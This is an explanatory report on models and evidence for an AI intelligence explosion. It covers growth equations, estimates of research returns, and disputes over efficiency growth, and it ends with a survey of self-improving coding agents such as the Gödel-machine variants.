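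He gives a similar warning that a rising growth rate does not by itself imply a blow-up. Many readers of the economic models would diagnose one if some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Continued for a year, that pattern would multiply the measure about 310 times, but the measure would stay finite however long the pattern lasted.

### Solomonoff's chips, with and without a floor

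Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, described the clearest example in 1985. In it, computers double in speed every two years. Once AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4 years. Chalmers's speed explosion uses the same arithmetic.

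Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, because making and installing chips takes at least that long. The first four doublings are unchanged and end after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles every three months, or sixteenfold each year. There is no longer a blow-up, but progress is still eight times as fast as before AI took over. By the end of the fifth year, computers are 512 times as fast as at the start.

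The length of the floor then decides the forecast:

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings after 3.5 years | Time of the tenth doubling | Yearly growth once at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 3 | 4.0 years | blow-up at 4 years |
| 1 month | 3 | 4.3 years | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 3 | 5.3 years | 16 times |
| 6 months | 3 | 7.0 years | 4 times |

These four scenarios look the same for three and a half years, so no one could tell them apart during that time from a record of past doublings, however precise. An engineer who knew how quickly a factory can change its process might be able to. This makes it more promising to study the floor on doubling time than the growth curve.

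Solomonoff's example leaves out rising difficulty, which Ord lists among the reasons why it is impractical.

Ord and Forethought differ on software, which may have much lower floors than chips. Forethought answers the objection that training a new model takes months by arguing that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut the training time to a third and leave a factor of ten for making the model larger. Forethought argues that as long as each run is somewhat faster than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so training would delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. By Ord's theorem, "somewhat faster" is not enough for a blow-up. Training runs of 2 months, 1 month, 20 days and 15 days, following the pattern 2/*n* months, get shorter every time, but their total length grows without limit. Ord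 also expects training times to hit a floor.

Forethought's conclusion may well survive in a weaker form, since an explosion in the ordinary sense only requires years of progress to happen in months, which is possible even if each round takes at least a week or two. Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Growth is exponential while humans do the research, then speeds up as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. The models of accelerating growth would apply only to the second phase. Some rounds are already very short, such as when a system rewrites its own harness in seconds. But Ord expects gains from such loops to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

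### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Davidson and colleagues extend the standard model to a network of research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Growth is explosive if these links and the economic loop together overcome diminishing returns.

The economic loop can push *p* above the threshold of 1, as a small change to the earlier equation shows. Let *λ* be 0.8 and *β* be 1. With fixed compute, *p* is 0.8 and progress slows down. Now suppose better AI earns money that buys chips, so compute rises as *A*^0.3. Research labour then rises as *A*^1.3 instead of *A*, and *p* becomes 1 + 1.3 × 0.8 − 1, or 1.04. This is above the threshold, although AI research is no easier than before. With the starting values used earlier, the blow-up would still be 25 years away, so crossing the threshold needn't mean that anything dramatic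 is near.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. That is a lot of automation, and the simulation doesn't give a date for reaching it. The six-year figure is also a blow-up time, so it is just as sensitive as other blow-up times. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, growth doesn't become infinite, and how much of the earlier rapid growth remains depends on that minimum.

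The paper also addresses bottlenecks, the kind of objection Thorstad raised with the algorithm that could become at most ten times faster because a tenth of it wasn't improved. That limit depends on the size of the unimproved fraction. If the part that AI can't do shrinks from a tenth to a twentieth and then to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 20 to 100 times. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is over how fast it will advance, which is an empirical question.

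### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives an equivalent for AI research:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

The recursive gain *a* measures how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better at it. *χ* is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and the hardening rate *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Together they give *R* = *aχ*/*σ*. If *R* is above 1, a small lead in capability grows from one development cycle to the next, and if *R* is below 1, the lead shrinks. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3 throughout. At the start *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 2, so *R* is 0.75. Later *χ* rises to 0.88 and *σ* to 2.5, which puts *R*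 just above 1.

In Jones's equation, if all the gain survives, the numerator of *R* is *λ* and the denominator is *β*, so *R* equals *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also has a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Models built in different ways reach similar thresholds, which is good evidence that the threshold follows from the logic of feedback, but this doesn't indicate which side of the threshold AI research is on.

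In Burtsev's model, extra money or staff speeds up a lead's growth and decay in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether *R* is above 1. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A well-funded field can progress quickly with *R* at 0.5, while a field whose *R* has just passed 1 may look ordinary to an observer. No amount of effort can make a lead grow faster than ln(*R*)/*τ* a year, where *τ* is the delay before an improvement starts to help research. With a six-month delay, a lead takes at least 3.6 years to double if *R* is 1.1, but could double every six months if *R* is 2.

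Burtsev illustrates the range with four scenarios that differ only in *a*. A fixed research approach has a limit. The scenarios place artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level breadth, halfway to that limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four-fifths of the way. In the baseline, which comes from surveys of experts, AGI arrives after 24 years.

| Recursive gain *a* | Years until AGI | Years until ASI | Years between them |
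|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

No data determine the values of *a*, and Burtsev presents the dates as illustrations. Across the table, the time until AGI varies about fivefold and the time from AGI to ASI varies 160-fold, so in this model a good forecast of when AGI arrives would do little to predict how long ASI takes to follow. That wait also depends on more than whether *R* is above the threshold of 1. In the row with *a* = 3, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, so the whole period from AGI to ASI is in the fading regime, yet it lasts 12 years instead of 72.

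*R* falls because of the assumed limit on capability. As capability approaches that limit, *σ* rises without bound and *R* drops to zero, so every explosion in the model eventually ends. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and start another explosion.

*R* can also be below 1 in every company but above 1 for the whole field. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a unit of improvement into 0.7 units of its own and 0.4 units for the other, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each loop would fade in isolation, but together they produce 1.1 units for each unit of improvement. In Burtsev's comparison of three such networks, an open one with less research effort than the others has the shortest gap between AGI and ASI, 2.8 years, although a better-funded global race reaches AGI first. A forecaster who accurately measured *R* at only one company could therefore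 predict that improvement will fade when it will grow across the field.

### Equations that fit the same data

These models are good at conditional questions. Given an equation, they show where its threshold lies and which quantities the date depends on most. They can't show that the equation is true, and equations that agree on everything measured so far can disagree completely about the rest. Here are three, each starting from *A* = 1, with speeds that stay within 3% of one another until *A* reaches 10:

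| Speed of growth | Years to 10 times the start | Years to 1,000 times | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*^1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | infinite |
| *A*(1 + 0.1 log *A*) | 2.1 | 5.3 | about 29 million |
| *A*^1.1 × (1 − *A*/1,000) | 2.1 | never | about 1,000 |

The first two models give nearly the same date for a thousandfold improvement, so the choice between them hardly matters for forecasting that date. The third model adds a ceiling to the first, which reduces growth by only 1% when *A* is 10. No plausible measurement of AI progress could detect a difference that small, so a forecaster would need other grounds for ruling out the ceiling, such as an argument about physical limits.

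Forethought offers some evidence for the power law. In many industries, including transistors and solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a roughly constant percentage, sometimes for decades. Economies as a whole have grown exponentially, as the research effort behind them grew faster. Forethought considers this evidence mostly indirect, and says that choosing the wrong equation is one of the mistakes that could overturn its analysis.

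The right measure to use for *A* is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues note that, for a given measure of efficiency, it may be unclear whether the equation should use the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. Ord finds that this choice matters least for predicting a blow-up, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. But some measures can reach infinity without an explosion. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete with a given reliability. A system that never failed at tasks of that kind would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be poor at everything the tasks leave out.

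Even if Jones's equation is right, past data may not be enough to predict when the blow-up would come. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists among its unsolved problems how to measure returns to research away from the "balanced growth path", where effort and results both grow at steady rates. Along that path, technology grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so researchers can calculate *r* from the two growth rates, but not *λ* and *β* separately. Suppose *r* is exactly 1.2 and the initial growth rate is 1 per year. The blow-up would come after 6 years if researchers never duplicated one another's work (*λ* = 1), after 12 if *λ* were 0.5, and after 24 if it were 0.25. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need data from a period when effort jumped or stalled, so they could see how quickly progress responded.

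## Estimates of research returns from past data

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the research returns, *r*, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is log 3 divided by log 2, or about 1.6. The calculation is easy, but both growth rates are poorly known.

### Measuring efficiency and effort

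Analysts measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power models needed to reach the same performance in different years. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that developers could reach the same performance with half the training compute after about 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some gains of this kind come from better data, although people usually call all of them "algorithmic progress".

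Most such studies measure the compute needed to train a model. A software intelligence explosion depends more directly on the compute needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. If researchers halve a model's size without making it worse, each copy needs half as much compute to run, but training needs only a quarter as much, because a model half the size also needs about half as much data. For such improvements, an *r* based on training compute would be twice as high as one based on running compute. Other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model, and Forethought expects training and running efficiency to have improved at roughly similar rates overall.

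Research effort is even harder to measure, because it isn't obvious what to count. Karthik Tadepalli collects several options in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Dividing the efficiency growth that Ho and colleagues found by each of them gives very different results:

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23 times | 4.8 |
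| OpenAI's staff since late 2022 | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| Staff and experiment compute, weighted by spending | 3.2 times | 0.9 |

The sector-wide count includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model. OpenAI's staff count leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the company used. Headcounts also don't measure changes in how good the average researcher is.

Economics offers a justification for the weighting in the last row. A company that spends its research budget well will move money between staff and compute until an extra dollar buys the same progress from either, so each one's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this method. Staff, experiment compute and efficiency each roughly tripled every year, which puts *r* at about 1. The calculation leaves out compute used to run AI for research, because companies don't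 publish how much they spend on it. This omission is becoming more serious, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than staff and experiment compute, the true *r* is lower.

### Estimates from different fields

In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on analyses of several kinds of software. For image recognition, Epoch AI had approximated research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Ho and Whitfill (2025) later estimated research returns for language models and image recognition.

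| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Learning to play games, by data needed | 1.6 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
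| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given | Forethought |

The last figure is the roughest. It is the median improvement across many classes of algorithm, 28% a year, divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The language model row is the most relevant, and the only one whose whole range is above 1.

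Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the data leave out. Most of the studies omit improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better supporting software. They thought including these might double *r*, and that including new abilities that don't show up as lower costs might double it again. This raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, and this growth would not continue in a software intelligence explosion.

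These adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields and are based more on judgement than on measurement. The final range runs from a clear slowdown to strong acceleration. Eth and Davidson also expect *r* to fall eventually, since a fixed set of chips can only support so much intelligence, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above the level of human researchers.

### Why capability and efficiency are both needed

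All these estimates treat AI research as a single quantity of work, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks that complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, which is its capability. On those tasks, one unit of compute does *ν* units of work, which is its efficiency. With a fixed stock of compute *Z*, AI therefore supplies *X* = *νZ* of research labour, measured in human researchers. There are also *L* humans, who can do any task. Total research output *R* then has two upper limits:

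*R* ≤ *L* + *X*

*R* ≤ *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another.

Suppose there are 100 human researchers, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and *σ* is 0.5. Even if greater efficiency made AI labour unlimited, output couldn't exceed 100 times what the humans would produce alone, because they would still have to do the other 10%. If *σ* is 0, the limit is ten times, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm with one part that engineers can't speed up. Now suppose greater capability lets AI do 99.9% of the tasks, but it supplies only as much labour as another 100 people. Output can then at most double, because the same compute has to cover more tasks.

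For progress to keep accelerating, both limits have to rise quickly. Tadepalli assumes that as the level of AI technology *A* rises, efficiency grows as *A*^*η* and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as *A*^(−*μ*). In the long run the slower limit controls research output, which grows as *A*^*m*, where *m* is the smaller of *η* and *μ*/(1 − *σ*). In Jones's equation, with its allowances for duplicated effort (*λ*) and rising difficulty (*β*), progress accelerates only if *λm* is greater than *β*. That requires

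*r*_E = *λη*/*β* > 1 and *r*_C = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

The efficiency returns, *r*_E, are the usual *r* applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, *r*_C, are the number of times the limit set by the human bottleneck doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

### An explosion in half the simulations

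To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four studies of efficiency growth and got a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so the returns come to 1.07.

Estimating the capability returns requires a measure of how many research tasks AI can do, but nobody has published a full list of such tasks. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli used the times that skilled people took on METR's test tasks, and calculated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

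Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew values for them at random 200,000 times:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred when both returns were above 1, which happened in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency returns fell short in 37% of draws, only the capability returns in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The share is close to half mainly because the central estimate of the efficiency returns is close to 1.

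Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between the inputs. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is sensitive to two choices. The calculation of how much work lies in long tasks uses only the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting *σ* to 0, the lowest value Tadepalli considers, would also reduce them to about 1.4, and making both changes would reduce them to 0.5. The median in the simulations was 2.01.

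The model also leaves out experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. The 49% therefore rests on the assumption that AI researchers never have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If an AI system had better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue, the model would count it only as a more efficient system, which probably understates its value. The data also cover different periods. The growth in staff dates from late 2022, but the study weighted most heavily in the efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

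### The dispute over efficiency growth

In that study, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of running openly available models fell for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency improved by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices fell faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score, but they also reflect better chips, changes in what companies charge, and spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

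Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to place many tests and AI models on a single scale. From this scale, the paper estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers all stages of training, is tenfold a year.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute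 to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute partly because the originals were inefficient. This is a good reason not to use the highest figures for *r*, which should compare one year's best methods with the next year's.

In other work, Gundlach and colleagues asked whether the gains would have happened without more compute. They retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the size of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a summary of the research, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale. Only the remaining factor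 of 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of scale.

Here is what each estimate implies for *r* if research effort grows about 2.4 times a year, as in Tadepalli's calculation:

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
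| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6 times | 2.1 |
| Ho (2026) | about 10 times | 2.7 |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | 3.2–4.8 |

The lowest row measures something different from the other rows. Models became thousands of times more efficient at large scale, but it is unclear whether researchers would keep finding such gains if the scale stopped growing. If most ideas help only on larger training runs than before, researchers would run out of them during a software intelligence explosion, even though *r* was well above 1 while the stock of chips was growing. If instead large runs mainly show which ideas work best, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding good ideas for the scale they already have. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute itself drives algorithmic progress. They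 note that this assumption rules out an explosion from software alone.

### When outsiders misjudge training compute

Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on knowing how much compute each model used, which companies seldom disclose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that outside estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

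Suppose analysts believe that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell ninefold over two years, or threefold a year. If the newer model actually used a third of the compute they thought, the fall was 27-fold, or 5.2-fold a year. With effort growing 2.4 times a year, *r* rises from 1.3 to 1.9. But if the analysts had also overestimated the older model's compute by a factor of three, the two errors would cancel and *r* would still be 1.3. The correction matters only if the overestimates have grown over time. They could easily have grown, since developers used to publish more about their models, but Kaplan's statement doesn't establish that they did across the industry.

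The correction barely affects Tadepalli's own efficiency figure, because half of that figure's weight comes from prices and the data in the other three studies end by 2023. It affects estimates that include recent models more, such as the sixfold and tenfold ones, and gives some reason to think that even these are too low.

Smaller training runs don't necessarily mean less research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company's final runs could therefore be small because it used a lot of compute to learn how to train more efficiently. In that case, both growth rates in the calculation of *r* would be higher than outsiders thought.

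Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well models predict text after the first stage of training. Outsiders could calculate efficiency growth directly from this record if they also knew how much compute was used to train each model. However, the result would leave out gains from the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

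Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is much more sceptical than Tadepalli. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

The model behind this argument is the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which finds the loop gain by multiplying three numbers:

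loop gain = *r* × (rise in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency growth)

Capability here is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single scale that came out of the *Rosetta Stone* work. The paper puts *r* at 1 and estimates that a 2.7-fold rise in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the score. The loop gain reaches 1 only if each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper estimates that each point has raised research effort by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. That makes the loop gain about 0.6, so the loop would have to be 1.7 times as strong for the gain to reach 1. The paper adds that the loop seems to be strengthening.

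The paper's calculation gives a gap of less than a factor of two, well short of Naam's five to ten. With the paper's other two numbers unchanged, Naam's figure would mean that each point of capability raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. Naam and Tadepalli seem to differ over this input, which measures how much extra research a better AI system makes possible. They don't need to disagree about *r*, which is 1 in the model and 1.07 for Tadepalli.

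The evidence on that input is weak enough to support either side. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a factor of about 4 for users of its Claude Mythos Preview model. If the capability score rose by 15 points while those benefits appeared, a factor of 4 means productivity rose 9% per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.6. A factor of 1.4 means about 2% per point and a loop gain of 0.15, which is inside Naam's range.

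The paper also describes a way to estimate the number from spending. Earlier research suggests one extra point of capability is about as useful as running 15 to 30% more copies of the same AI system. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort, and the loop is five to ten times too weak. If it accounts for half, each point adds 7.5 to 15%, and the loop is close to sustaining itself. No company has published this share, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests the share may be changing quickly.

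Naam and Tadepalli could also both be right, because Naam describes the loop today and Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run. If AI supplies a tenth of research labour and can do enough tasks to use all its compute, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research labour by only 0.1% in Tadepalli's model. Once AI supplies nearly all the labour, the same gain raises the total by almost 1%. A loop that now has a tenth of the strength needed could therefore reach the threshold without a change in *r*.

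Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call their estimates "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Returns when AI does the research

Every estimate of *r* comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do it, and the returns could be higher or lower. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than human researchers do, since they can copy themselves and share what they know. AI systems could also check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. With these changes, the same effort would produce more progress than it did in the past.

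AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. It is likely to help most where a computer can check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and least where testing an idea requires a long, expensive training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends because the parts AI can't improve eventually limit progress. A researcher measuring progress in the early months would find a high *r*, but progress would stall unless AI learned to improve those parts too.

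Historical data can't show which of these effects is larger. The first useful evidence will come from companies where AI already does a substantial part of the research, but outsiders see little of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to avoid helping competitors.

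## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

An AI system can get better at its work without getting better at improving itself. Suppose two systems start from zero on a scale with no upper limit. The first gains 5 points every round. The second gains 1 point in round 1, and each later gain is 10% larger than the one before. After ten rounds the scores are 50 and about 16, so anyone who looked only at the scores would prefer the first system, but the second overtakes it in round 29. An intelligence explosion requires the second kind of improvement, so experimenters have to measure how a system's rate of improvement changes as well as how high it scores.

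The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system can keep producing better agents while the improver, the part that makes the changes, stays the same. The most useful control is therefore a second run with the improver frozen in its original form. If the run with an editable improver produces better agents, the edits to the improver probably helped.

### A machine that waits for a proof

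Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which predates large language models, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. While the program works on its task, a component called the proof searcher looks for proofs about that code. The program rewrites itself, including the proof searcher, only when it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal better than keeping the old code and searching further. Schmidhuber shows that such rewrites are the best possible, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on what anyone can prove.

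Such a machine would pass both tests by construction, since every change would be real and would take later changes into account. But useful proofs are almost never available. For example, a testing tool designed for one set-up can confuse a coding agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how a language model with billions of learned numbers reacts to it, and nobody has a theory exact enough to prove how it will react. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also prove, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary self-modification is an improvement, though this doesn't rule out proofs about particular changes.

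A further difficulty arises when the machine builds a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose the machine acts only when its rules of proof, *T*, show that an action is safe, and the successor will do the same. The machine can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance. If it could, it would have little need for a successor. It would instead have to argue in general that the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe, that whatever *T* proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

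The middle step fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for some statement *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. If *T* could prove its own reliability for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own reliability for every statement. The machine could approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A machine that required only high confidence, rather than proof, would avoid the obstacle but lose the guarantee that made the design attractive.

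### Changing code by trial

The self-improving systems that researchers have built test each change instead of proving anything about it. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, a short program takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and keeps the best one. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. Later versions were better improvers on average when the model was GPT-4, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The language model never changed in either case, so the same process could make the program better or worse depending on a component it did not modify.

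Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a whole coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit and run code. The run begins with one simple agent and repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
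3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Agents could alter their tools, instructions and the order in which they worked, while the language model, the tests and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from open-source projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as editing particular passages instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

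These improvements helped outside the run. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best scored 59.5%. The improvements transferred less evenly to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes how the Darwin system picks parents. At each step, the new system either tests an existing agent on one more task or has an agent write a child. It judges each potential parent by the pooled results of that agent and all its descendants, so an agent with mediocre results is more likely to be picked if its descendants do well. The system adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents, so 800 tests produce about 55 agents.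 The researchers wrote the new selection rule, and everything else that the Darwin system held fixed stays fixed here.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this selection rule but gave agents better evidence. In the earlier systems, an agent usually edits itself after studying one failure. Here it can instead compare its attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task.

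| System | New agents | Test | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 80 | SWE-bench sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | 80 | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | about 55 | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley | about 220 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel | 24 | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel | 24 | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

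There are fewer generations than new agents, because many agents share a parent. Even 80 generations would be a short record for judging how the process behaves in the long run.

The starting scores vary mainly because the systems use different base models. The Mendel system's first agent ran on a 2026 model and, before changing any of its own code, scored higher than the best agents from the Darwin and Huxley systems. People outside the self-improvement loop produced that advantage by training a better model.

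Small tests also make it hard to rank the methods. When Wang and colleagues ran three systems from the same start on 60 SWE-bench tasks, theirs solved 34, the Darwin system 32 and an older system called SICA 30. The standard error of each score is about 6 percentage points, or nearly four tasks, so the order could easily change if the test were repeated. The gain from the common starting score of 24 is more convincing, although picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates it somewhat. The best agent from the 500-task run scored 40.1% on problems the run had never used, compared with 34.8% for the agent the run started with.

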